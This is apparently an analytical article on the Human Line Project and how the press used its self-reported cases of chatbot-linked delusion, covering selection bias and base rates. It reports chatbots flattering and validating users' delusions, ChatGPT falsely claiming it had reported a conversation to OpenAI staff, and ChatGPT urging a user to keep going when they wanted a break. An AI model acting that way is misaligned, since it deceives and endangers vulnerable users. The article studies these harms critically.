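# Press Coverage and Criticism of Etienne Brisson's Human Line Project

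## What the Human Line Project is and how it collects cases

The Human Line Project is a Canadian support and advocacy group for people who lost touch with reality, or came to other harm, during heavy use of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Trois-Rivières, Quebec, founded it in 2025 at age 25. The group runs an online support community and collects written accounts of harm from the people affected and from their friends and relatives. No official surveillance data on such episodes existed, so journalists came to rely on the project for numbers, quotations and people to interview. That reliance is open to four objections: people who come forward are not a random sample; nobody knows how often such episodes happen among chatbot users at large; chatbot use may not have caused a crisis that occurred during it; and alarming stories can suggest more than the evidence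 supports.

Brisson had flipped houses, worked as a business coach and managed crews of student painters, according to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), a profile for the Canadian business news site The Logic. He had not worked in technology or psychology. In March 2025, a relative of his became convinced that a ChatGPT-based companion was sentient and spent about three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson looked for help for families in that position and found very little.

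Journalists and some clinicians informally use "AI psychosis" to describe delusions or other psychotic symptoms that arise or worsen during chatbot use. It is not a recognized diagnosis, as Lee (2025) notes in *Lost in the loop*, an article for the telecoms company Telus. The press uses the term loosely. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*, Harrison Dupré (2026) applies it to suicidal crises as well as delusions and paranoia. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A delusion is a single symptom, a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, while psychosis is a broader set of symptoms that can include hallucinations and disorganized thought.

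The support group uses the word "spiral" for an episode in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together, and "spiraler" for someone who has been through one. In the project's counts, a "case" is one account of harm that somebody submitted or that the project collected. The person it describes may never have seen a doctor or joined the support group.

### From Reddit posts to a web form

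Brisson began by searching Reddit for people who had posted about such episodes and sending them private messages inviting them to fill in a Google form. He had two questionnaires, one about the respondent's own experience and one about a friend's or relative's. Patriquin says he messaged more than 100 people. In *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, Brisson recalls messaging "probably 25 people" in the first week. Both figures could be right, because the messages must have continued well after the first batch. One recipient was Allan Brooks, an Ontario man whose episode began only in May 2025. The choice of figure affects any estimate of the response rate, since ten replies is 40% of 25 but less than 10% of more than 100.

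Patriquin and Michigan Public both report ten replies in the first week, six of which described a hospitalization or a death. Summaries of a July 2025 report by the technology news site Futurism instead give six of eight, perhaps because Brisson was counting at a slightly different time. None of the accounts mentions hospital records or death certificates to support the six reports, and Patriquin calls them "claims".

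Accounts of Brisson's purpose differ slightly. NPR and Logic present Brisson as a worried relative looking for answers. In The Hustle's later profile, *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brisson first approached policymakers, lawyers and academics, learned that the research was lacking, and turned to Reddit for what the profile calls "proof of concept". Brisson also recalled thinking early on that "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits by many people over the same product. The motives are compatible, but Brisson seems to have had courts and legislators in mind from early on.

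Sources also disagree about when the project began. Patriquin dates the launch to the end of March 2025, while the relative was still in hospital, and The Hustle also gives March. Harrison Dupré writes in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, a November 2025 Futurism article, that Brisson founded it "over the summer". March is better supported, since two accounts agree on it and tie it to the hospital stay. But the three-week stay ended in mid-April, so it must have begun in the second half of March. Brisson therefore had at most a couple of weeks to prepare a launch at the end of that month, and what he launched was probably little more than the forms and a list of people to write to. The summer date fits the project's public debut, since Futurism first covered the support group in July.

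By August the project had a form on its own website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the form and analyses the responses received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. Most of the paper's contributors are at King's College London. Brisson, a co-author, supplied and curated the data, while the King's researchers coded and analysed it independently.

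The version for friends and relatives has thirteen items. Respondents give a name, the affected person's age and country, their own relationship to that person, and the chatbot involved. (One item reads "What is your gender?", which on a form about somebody else leaves it unclear whose gender the answer gives.) Next come the questions about the episode itself:

- whether the person said that the AI was conscious, alive or real;
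- how the person's behavior or emotions changed, as free text;
- whether the person withdrew from real-world relationships;
- what harm followed, from a checklist of thirteen kinds plus "other", running from anxiety and isolation through job loss, divorce and arrest to hospitalization and death;
- when it happened.

This version has no field for a medical record, a chat log or the name of a treating clinician. It also has no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, so for roughly half the reports there is almost no information on whether the person had been ill before.

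In November 2025, Patriquin found that staff and volunteers were still scrolling through Reddit and other forums and sending questionnaires to people who described harm, even though the project also had a form. The collection therefore includes both people who contacted the project themselves and people it sought out, which is one reason to be wary of treating it as a representative sample.

### What checking there is

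The project has no documented procedure for verifying a case before counting it. The King's researchers call the reports "unverified". They could not contact respondents or request records to check them, because the project had removed names and contact details before sharing the data, as privacy required.

Morrin and colleagues screened 237 responses, 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand, and discarded 52 that were empty, duplicated or too thin to use. That left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. First-degree relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts and partners wrote 27, while friends, former partners, in-laws and others wrote the rest. Pairs of raters with clinical experience then coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. The paired raters agreed 71% of the time on whether an account described delusions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (kappa measures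 agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). The researchers call this agreement moderate and suggest that short, retrospective accounts often leave out how firmly the person held the belief. Neither the screening nor the coding could establish that the events took place.

A few cases, a small fraction of the total, have had more scrutiny. Patriquin viewed screenshots of the conversations between Brisson's relative and the chatbot, and Moore and colleagues worked from full chat logs, some of which came through the project.

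### The published counts

The project's running total has appeared in the press at irregular intervals, usually as a single number.

| Date | Published figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 30 to 50 cases | press reports |
| August 2025 | 59 cases | The Wall Street Journal, via Slashdot |
| 14 November 2025 | more than 125 stories | Lee |
| November 2025 | nearly 250 claims of harm | Harrison Dupré |
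| 27 November 2025 | more than 240 cases | Patriquin |
| March 2026 | 22 countries, 15 suicides, 90 hospitalizations | The Guardian |
| 16 April 2026 | 376 self-reported cases | The Observer, via the Pulitzer Center |
| 2026, after March | 414 cases in 31 countries | BBC |

Lee's figure was almost certainly out of date when it was published, given the two other November counts. The other counts rise steadily, and the latest known total is 414.

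The Observer investigation, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), describes all 376 cases as "psychiatric emergencies", which seems stronger than the reports allow. Among the 185 usable accounts from the web form, Morrin and colleagues found a hospital admission in 39 (21%) and clearly described delusional beliefs in 102 (55%). Many of the others concern isolation, a broken relationship or a lost job. These are real harms if the accounts are accurate, but not all are emergencies. Harrison Dupré's phrase, "individual claims of harm", fits the material better.

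The public count may also include the kinds of entries that the King's team excluded. The project had 59 cases in August 2025, about when the analyzed web-form responses begin, and received 237 responses by early February 2026. Adding all 237 gives 296, close to the roughly 305 that a straight line between the November and April totals gives for the same date. Adding only the 185 usable accounts gives 244. These are rough calculations from press figures, and cases that volunteers found on Reddit could easily make up the gap, so the comparison is only a reason to ask whether the project removes duplicates and blanks before it announces a number.

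The figures for the most serious outcomes also differ. The Guardian reported 15 suicides and 90 hospitalizations in March 2026, whereas the web-form reports up to the start of February contain four suicides and 39 hospitalizations. The most likely explanation is that the Guardian's totals cover every route by which the project learns of a case, including the early Reddit replies, which described unusually severe cases. If so, most of the deaths in the project's totals are missing from the web-form reports, the only part of the collection that researchers have analyzed in print.

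### The support group

The support group's membership is easy to confuse with the case count because the two numbers were close for a while. The group started as four people in a Reddit chat and had about two dozen active members in July 2025. In November 2025, Harrison Dupré reported nearly 200 members and nearly 250 claims of harm. The members included spiralers, friends and family, and a handful of mental health professionals and AI researchers. The Hustle, writing after April 2026, put membership at about 400, with some 20 people at the meetings each week.

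When the Reddit chat became unwieldy, the group moved to Discord, a platform for private text channels and calls. Screening was loose at first, and several people still in crisis got in and posted long, often AI-generated messages about their beliefs, or argued with members who doubted them. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before admitting them, and newcomers write an introduction explaining why they are there. This is the most careful vetting the project is known to do, but it only determines who can join the group, not which accounts count as cases.

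Friends and family have their own channel. Spiralers early in recovery often want to talk through what they believed, sometimes with lingering affection for the chatbot. That can be hard to hear for someone whose marriage has just ended over the same kind of belief. Most other channels and one general weekly call are open to everyone. The moderators present all of this as peer support and say it does not replace therapy.

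### Lawyers, universities and money

Patriquin calls the project part outreach initiative, part "triage centre". It refers people to counselling services, connects them with lawyers and journalists, and helps them share their stories and data with academics. Its stated aim is to make AI companies change how their systems interact with people. Brisson expects pressure on the companies to come first from the courts and later from government rules.

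In March 2025, during the project's first weeks, Brisson contacted Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project, a non-profit in Washington, D.C. Jain was already co-counsel in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. She told Patriquin that working out how to collaborate took a while, and that Brisson "seemed sincere and willing to share his materials". In November 2025 Jain's organization and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions, dependency and suicides. (Patriquin's "last month" would put the filing in October, but Moore and colleagues and Michigan Public both give November.) The Human Line Project sent people to the lawyers, including Brooks, who by the time of the filing was also the project's first employee. A plaintiff against OpenAI was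 therefore helping to run the organization that journalists were consulting about OpenAI's product.

The project gave King's College London its web-form data for free. It also provided chat logs for Moore and colleagues' Stanford-led study, and The Logic (2026) reported that much of the study's data came from the project. A collaboration with the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tüfekçi was at a preliminary stage in late 2025.

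By then, Brisson and the project's vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, whom Brisson had once mentored in business, had put in $65,000 of their own savings, and they expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. The project had about 15 employees and volunteers. Brisson, now its chief executive, declared in the King's paper that he is not paid for the role. The project was still self-funded when The Hustle spoke to Brisson in 2026, with enough money from his earlier businesses to last perhaps another year and a half before it would need other revenue.

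## How news outlets used the project as a source

Reporters quoted Brisson as a spokesman who could explain what was happening, cited the Human Line Project's case count to show how widespread it was, found interviewees through the project's support group, and told readers that the group existed. They had to take Brisson's word for the case count, but they could check the accounts of people they met through the group by reading their chat logs and calling their therapists.

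The coverage began before the project had a public profile. In *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, a Futurism article of 23 July, Wilkins (2025) wrote that Futurism and other technology outlets had been reporting such breakdowns "for months", and linked to a New York Times story from June. Futurism's first report on the support group also came out in July, so reporters were already looking for cases when the project became a convenient source.

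### Spokesman, count, contact list and signpost

In early August, Brisson told The Wall Street Journal that "we're hearing almost one case a day organically now". Landymore repeated the remark in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*, Futurism's summary of the story. The published totals rose by about 180 between August and late November, which roughly matches that rate, although the increase includes cases that volunteers went looking for.

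Brisson also offered explanations, telling the Journal that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was especially damaging. He later told Patriquin that chatbots were like cults and told Harrison Dupré that a spiral was like an abusive relationship. Patriquin wrote that Brisson's view of chatbots came "almost entirely" from what had happened to his relative. Brisson is a good source on what members tell him, but reporters had better sources on why chatbots behave this way, and some consulted them.

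The project's case count gave reporters a figure they knew they lacked. In September, Harrison Dupré told the mental health podcast Depresh Mode that "we don't have data" and "I can't give you a number". By November, Harrison Dupré had printed Brisson's figure of nearly 250, cautiously using the word "claims". Patriquin went further, presenting a similar total as "a snapshot of a far larger crisis". Longmore, in *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling*, a December article for The National, wrote that the project had gathered data from "about 200 members", which seems to conflate the support group's membership with the case count.

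Journalists found people to interview through the group's Discord server. CNN joined it for Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, published in early September. The moderators also invited journalists to meet members who wanted to talk, according to Michigan Public. Longmore interviewed three people from the group: Brooks, by then its chief moderator; Adam Thomas, who had ended up sleeping in his van in rural Oregon on what he believed was a mission; and Joe Alary of Toronto, who had lost tens of thousands of dollars trying to build an "AI brain".

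Outlets mostly sent readers to the group just by mentioning it. In *Digital delusions*, published on the blog Boing Boing on 25 July, Bellamy (2025) relied on Futurism's report to tell readers that a support group now existed. Futurism also asked readers who knew somebody in trouble to email its newsroom, which gave it a supply of cases that did not come through Brisson.

### Allan Brooks and the full transcript

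The most thorough report of the year, The New York Times' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, was published in August and covered a single case. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, was a divorced father of three with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that current methods for modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

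Over the next few days the exchange grew into a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT's replies reassured him each time. He named the chatbot Lawrence. When the chatbot's output said the theory had broken the encryption protecting global payments, he began warning the authorities, including the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. He skipped meals, slept little and used more cannabis than usual. Late in May he described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose reply put the chance that it was true at close to zero, and he stopped believing it.

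Brooks gave the reporters his entire chat history, which ran to more than 3,000 pages and a million words, about 90,000 of them his own. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search and summarize the rest, and wrote code to check the statistics. They also sent excerpts to outside readers. The mathematician Terence Tao found no merit in the formulas. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified where the replies turned from accurate to flattering and said ChatGPT's memory across chats might make such drift worse. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, saw signs of mania with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist told the reporters he did not think Brooks had been psychotic.

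The reporters also tested whether other chatbots had the same problem as ChatGPT. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and asked each model for the next reply. Both went along with the supposed breakthrough much as ChatGPT had. The test was small and used one man's messages, but it provided evidence about the models' behavior that no number of recollected cases could.

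None of this work depended on the Human Line Project. The reporters found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit, where Brisson was also looking for people. The syndicated article mentions only that he had joined "a support group". Patriquin lists "The Times" among the outlets that had named the project, and at least one reader found the group through the article, so the online version may have carried a name or a link. Futurism's rewrite of the story names the project.

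Later reporting complicates the account in which a second chatbot simply rescued Brooks. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life feature, reports that Brooks had already consulted Gemini about a week earlier, and that it had told him such a theory would make him a modern-day Einstein. Gemini gave the deflating answer only when he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical.

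The man's obsession is well documented, but the often-repeated figure of 300 hours over 21 days is less certain. It averages more than 14 hours a day, and he still had a job and looked after children every other week. Milton gives "more than 10 hours a day" and counts 19 days. The New York Times's note on its methods does not explain how the reporters counted hours, and the figure may include time when the chat was open but idle.

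On 26 November 2025, the Canadian public broadcaster CBC interviewed Brooks on its radio program The Current for an episode titled *How ChatGPT drove this man to psychosis* (2025). The published description mentions his lawsuit against OpenAI but not the Human Line Project or his work for it, though either may have come up on air. The title treats it as settled that Brooks had psychosis, a diagnosis his therapist had rejected, and that ChatGPT caused it.

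### Chats that did not come from the project

The Wall Street Journal's August story drew on public ChatGPT conversations as well as on Brisson. In a journalism award submission, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the newspaper described how its reporter Sam Schechner heard that a mass of ChatGPT conversations had become searchable online, and how the data reporter Sam Kessler located and collected them. Among thousands of these chats, the reporters found dozens that "exhibited delusional characteristics". In one, ChatGPT's replies included claims of contact with alien beings. In another, which lasted nearly five hours, ChatGPT helped a user invent a new physics called "The Orion Equation" and encouraged the user to continue when they wanted a break because the work was driving them crazy.

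These logs did not come through Brisson's form, and they do not rely on anyone's memory of what a chatbot wrote. Even if every account the project holds were exaggerated, the logs would still show ChatGPT generating this kind of text for ordinary users.

Landymore called the chats a "random assortment", but the collection included only chats that users had chosen to share. Someone who believes they have overturned established physics has more reason to share a chat than someone who asked for a recipe. Someone who thinks the authorities are watching may instead keep the chat secret, which could bias the collection the other way. Readers also cannot tell from a log alone whether the user believed any of it or was writing fiction, testing the system or playing along. The proportion of delusional chats in the collection therefore cannot be used as an estimate for ChatGPT users in general.

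The Journal also found cases independently of Brisson's list, including the most serious ones it covered. In July, its reporter Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism who was hospitalized with psychosis after ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had made a scientific breakthrough. A tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, led her to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with the chatbot.

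### What reporters checked and what they disclosed

The table compares the main reports on four points. The lawsuits against OpenAI date from November 2025, so earlier reports had none to disclose.

| Report | Caution about unverified accounts | Clinician quoted | Company's reply | The project and the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landymore, August 2025, from the Journal | None | Psychiatrist | OpenAI's public statements | Not yet filed |
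| The New York Times, August 2025 | Reporters had the transcript | Psychiatrist and Brooks's therapist | Yes | Not yet filed |
| Gold, September 2025 | Explicit | Psychiatrist | Yes | Not yet filed |
| Harrison Dupré, November 2025 | "Claims" | None | Yes | Brooks's suit only |
| Patriquin, November 2025 | "Claims", for the first replies | None | None | Brooks's suit, his job and the referrals |
| Longmore, December 2025 | Attributed to the speakers | Psychologist | Yes | Brooks's suit and the project's links with lawyers |
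| Michigan Public, January 2026 | Only for OpenAI's figure | None | Yes | Brooks's suit only |
| Milton, March 2026 | None | None | Yes | Brooks's suit and his job |

Gold's CNN report is the only one that plainly warns readers about the group's stories, in a single sentence that other outlets could have copied: "CNN has not independently confirmed these stories". In the story that Michigan Public carried, NPR's reporter warned that NPR could not verify OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, but gave no such warning about Brisson's account of his first ten replies.

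Articles relied less on clinicians as coverage shifted from the phenomenon to the people in the support group. Gold cited Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had examined and admitted 12 patients with psychosis that chatbots had partly made worse. Longmore cited a psychologist who had never treated anyone with the problem. Harrison Dupré quoted no clinician, though the article mentioned a newly released case study from Sakata's university.

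Some of the outside experts quoted in the coverage later worked with the project or its data. Hamilton Morrin, the King's College London psychiatrist who described a "feedback loop" to the Journal in August 2025, later led the analysis of the project's web-form reports, with Brisson as a co-author. Jared Moore, the Stanford researcher who commented on Brooks's transcript for The New York Times, later studied chat logs that the project supplied. Nothing suggests that either had a tie to the project when he spoke to reporters, and it is reasonable for specialists to study its data. But a journalist who wanted an independent view in 2026 would have needed to look beyond the first experts named in earlier coverage.

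Patriquin's profile was the most forthcoming about litigation, explaining that the project referred Brooks to the lawyers and employed him from September 2025. Milton writes instead that Brooks himself approached the lawyer Meetali Jain in June. Both accounts may be true if the project pointed him to Jain and he then contacted her. Two months after the suits, NPR reported that Brisson was "interested in expanding the group's work into advocacy", although the project had already sent plaintiffs to a law group. Readers needed to know about those referrals because Brisson had told Longmore that "litigation is probably the only way to get change". The New York Times was stricter about its own interests and disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

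### The same people in many stories

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Brooks's story appeared in at least ten outlets: The New York Times, Futurism, CNN, Fortune, ProPakistani, CBC, The Logic, The National, NPR and Toronto Life. CNN's reporters reviewed his exchanges with ChatGPT, and Milton included an analysis by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools over a conversation of more than 200 messages and found that 86% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. He also established that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI staff.

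Other versions were rewrites, some of them recognizable by their wording. Futurism and Fortune (2025) both wrote that ChatGPT had led Brooks down a "dark rabbit hole" and continued with the phrase "the fate of the world rested on what he did next". One probably drew on the other. Fortune also called him a "small-business owner", although he had closed his business during his divorce and was working as a recruiter. A day later, ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025) repeated the description, crediting both Fortune and the Times. Futurism changed the original's "high-level encryption" to "high-level inscription". It also left out the psychiatrist and the therapist and referred to "Brooks' mania" as a fact, so its readers could not tell that anyone disputed the diagnosis.

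Rewriting could also make one person look like two. Futurism's July report on the support group, which Bellamy quoted, described an unnamed Toronto man whose trouble began with a question about pi. This was almost certainly Brooks, a few weeks before the Times named him. Landymore's summary of the Journal's chat logs includes two unnamed men, one whom ChatGPT had told he could fly and another who went to hospital three times after coming to believe that he could bend time. The first matches Eugene Torres, an accountant whom the Times had written about earlier, and the second is very likely Irwin, from the Journal's own July profile. A reader of all these stories could easily have counted the three men as six.

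Some people who saw one major story also became interviewees in a later one. A man from upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James, recognized his own experience in the Times article, contacted the support group and then appeared in Gold's report for CNN. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, saw Brooks on CNN, wrote to him, joined the Discord server and appeared in Harrison Dupré's November article. The resemblance between their stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men had used Brooks's account to understand their own experiences before a reporter interviewed them. Their experiences were still separate, and James showed CNN his chat logs.

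News outlets continued to feature the same people in 2026. NPR's January story featured Brooks, James and Dex, a moderator whom Harrison Dupré had interviewed two months earlier. In March, Milton wrote about Brooks and Alary. The title of a CBS News report from around the end of May, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, closely matches what Micky Small, a former crisis counselor in California, had told Longmore in December about meetings ChatGPT arranged with a partner who did not exist. The coverage also included new people. NPR interviewed a woman worried about her mother's attachment to a chatbot, and Milton found Tom Millar, a former correctional officer from Sudbury, Ontario, who had applied to the Vatican to become pope.

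## What self-selected testimonies can show without a base rate

Reporters kept interviewing the same few people, so most of the project's cases reached readers only as part of a total. The main objection to that total is that the cases are self-selected. Six of Brisson's first ten replies mentioned a death or a hospitalization, but everyone he wrote to had already described harm online, and those who replied chose to do so. The 60% rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary ChatGPT users.

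Hospitalizations can be heavily overrepresented in self-selected testimonies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people get into trouble with a chatbot and 20 of them are hospitalized. If half of those 20 tell their story, but only 1% of the other 980 do, the collection will have ten hospital cases and about ten others. About half the accounts would then describe a hospitalization, although only 2% of the 1,000 people were hospitalized.

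The project's real figures also vary with how it recruits. On 26 January 2026, Brisson told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that the project had 300 cases, with 82 hospitalizations and a dozen deaths, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. At most 31% of those cases involved hospitalization or death, about half the share in the first ten replies. Of the web-form accounts that the King's College London researchers analyzed, 21% involved hospital admission. A public form probably attracts milder cases than private messages to people who have just posted about a crisis.

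Other percentages from the collection have the same weakness. Brisson has said that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reported the figure with a caveat about "inherent selection bias". The Guardian wrote in March 2026 that more than 60% of the project's members had no history of mental illness, and *Can the Human Line Project, a Nonprofit, Solve AI Delusion, Psychosis?* (Stephen, 2026) repeated the number. Self-selection could easily inflate it. When someone with long-standing schizophrenia relapses while using ChatGPT, the family already has an explanation, whereas a family with no such history has more reason to look for one and may find Brisson.

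### Publicity and the growing count

A running total can only go up, so the project's rising total means little. A faster rise would be more informative, but the published totals don't clearly show one. Rounded press figures give rough rates of 11 new cases a week between early August and late November 2025, seven from then until mid-April 2026, and nine from then until 8 June, when Mills Rodrigo put the total at almost 450. The total rose fastest in the first period, when The New York Times and CNN told Brooks's story and the lawsuits against OpenAI began.

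Publicity brings in cases directly. Chad Nicholls and James, the man from upstate New York, both got in touch after seeing Brooks's story in the news. By then Nicholls had spent six months absorbed in ChatGPT, and James, according to Michigan Public, was still planning to rescue his chatbot from OpenAI. Both episodes were well under way before anyone could count them. Harrison Dupré reports that Brisson half-jokingly calls Brooks the project's "spiral-breaker" because his story has led other users to doubt their own beliefs. A widely read article can therefore end some episodes while raising the case count.

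The count would also grow if volunteers spent more hours on Reddit, or if more people used chatbots, even if the risk to each person stayed the same. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million by June 2026. When the new testimonies arrived is therefore poor evidence of when the harm happened or whether it is becoming more common, though this doesn't make the testimonies false.

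### Cases that never arrive

Self-selection also leaves cases out. Brooks told NPR of "the shame I felt, the embarrassment I felt", and Brisson told The Hustle that his own relative is still ashamed, even though he now understands that the chatbot was not sentient. Many people who feel such shame will not fill in a form for a stranger. People who have died cannot report their experiences, and their relatives may never have seen the chats. James's friends knew that he was excited about an AI project, but had no idea how far it had gone.

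People who still hold the belief have no reason to report harm. Brooks gets as many emails from people insisting they were never delusional as from people like Nicholls.

The project has almost certainly missed many episodes, perhaps far more than it has found. If the accounts are accurate and nobody is counted twice, its total is a minimum for the number of episodes that people connect with a chatbot. Chatbots may have caused fewer episodes than that total, because some of the people counted might have fallen ill anyway.

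### How many people would have fallen ill anyway

Psychiatry has estimates of the ordinary rate. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled the available studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 person-years, a person-year being one person observed for one year. For ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the sum is

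800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000.

About 213,000 users would have a first psychotic episode in a year, or more than 580 a day, if chatbots had no effect.

This assumes that the 800 million are the same people all year, that they are all adults under 65, and that they fall ill as often as the people in the studies. None of these assumptions is exactly right. Some users are teenagers, and 79% of the studies in the review come from Europe, while rates vary widely from place to place. The review's margin of error, 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, gives between 176,000 and 254,000 episodes. A study in rural eastern England, *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, found 31.2 per 100,000, which would give about 250,000. Half the pooled rate would still give more than 100,000.

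The next table adds a chatbot effect of various sizes to the same calculation.

| Assumed effect of chatbots on the rate | First episodes a year among 800 million users | Extra episodes a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213,000 | 0 |
| 1% higher | 215,000 | 2,100 |
| 10% higher | 234,000 | 21,300 |
| Twice as high | 426,000 | 213,000 |

The project's cases are compatible with every row. Many of the nearly 450 accounts describe a divorce or a lost job and no delusion. Even if all of them were first psychotic episodes in ChatGPT users, they would make up only about 0.2% of the episodes expected over the same 14 months if chatbots had no effect. Every one of these people could have become ill anyway and happened to be using ChatGPT at the time. Or chatbots could be causing more than 20,000 extra episodes a year, of which the project would have found fewer than one in fifty.

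The ordinary rate of psychosis may also help explain why men outnumber women among the project's cases. Jongsma and colleagues found psychotic disorders 1.44 times as common among men as among women, so the difference need not come from how men use chatbots.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI and Anthropic can search the conversations of all their users, including those who would never write to Brisson. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Journalists multiplied the first figure by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people.

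OpenAI's weekly figure of 560,000 people isn't comparable with the base rate, which counts only first episodes of psychosis. The base rate works out at about 4,100 first episodes a week among 800 million people, so OpenAI's figure is about 137 times as large. But OpenAI's figure can include people who have lived with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder for decades, people having a relapse, and people with mania but no psychosis. Someone who is ill for three months can also be counted every week.

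OpenAI's 0.07% estimate also includes false alarms. The company compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it produces about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI published no error rate for the estimate and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It also didn't compare ChatGPT users with people who don't use chatbots, or with the same users before they started.

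The second large study looked at what the chatbot wrote. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that included Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The study found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, sometimes to the point of ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

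The similarity between 0.07% and 0.076% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted individual conversations and diagnosed nobody. Their category of distortions is also much wider than psychosis. With moderate cases included, the distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, so the category could include a user whom Claude wrongly assured that a colleague secretly liked them. About 40% of the traffic was software development, where such distortions were rare, so the rate may not hold for a chatbot that people use differently.

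In the study, most users who had taken up a distorted belief went on believing it and expressed no regret, which supports the suspicion that many such people never report harm to anyone. The researchers also found that worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. They acknowledge that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise. A change in who comes forward could likewise explain a rise in Brisson's count.

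Neither company's number measures how often chatbots cause harm. To measure that, researchers would need to follow chatbot users and comparable non-users over time and count the diagnosed episodes in both groups.

### A blog survey and a hospital's records

The closest thing to a prevalence study was a 2025 reader survey by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to commit to the survey before he told them its subject because, as he explained in *Open Thread 395*, people involved with the subject would otherwise be more likely to take part. This precaution addresses the same bias that affects Brisson's form.

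Alexander reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. The 4,156 respondents knew of 77 cases among their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends. If each had about 150 such contacts, that is 77 cases in 623,400 people, or one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year. As a check, he asked how many of the same contacts were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers were close to the known rates.

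Sixty of the cases were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit the category. Of these people, 19 already had a psychotic illness and another 19 had some other risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six had gone from no known risk to full psychosis, so Alexander put the strict rate at one in 100,000 a year. By his count, 37% had no known earlier problem, compared with the "more than 60%" reported for the project's members. The two groups are not fully comparable, but self-selection would produce a gap in that direction.

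His strict rate is about 4% of the ordinary incidence of psychosis. At that rate, about 8,000 of 800 million users would be affected each year, which would be very hard to see in national health statistics. But the estimate rests on six second-hand descriptions, and people are more likely to know that a friend is called Michael than to know his psychiatric history. Those six people might also have become ill without a chatbot.

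Hospital records don't depend on people volunteering their stories. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 study, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". The researchers judged that 28 patients had AI psychosis and called it an "infrequent but real phenomenon". The search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes, so 28 is probably too low. The researchers compared these patients only with others whose notes mentioned AI, so the study doesn't show how common AI psychosis is among chatbot users.

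### The "far larger crisis"

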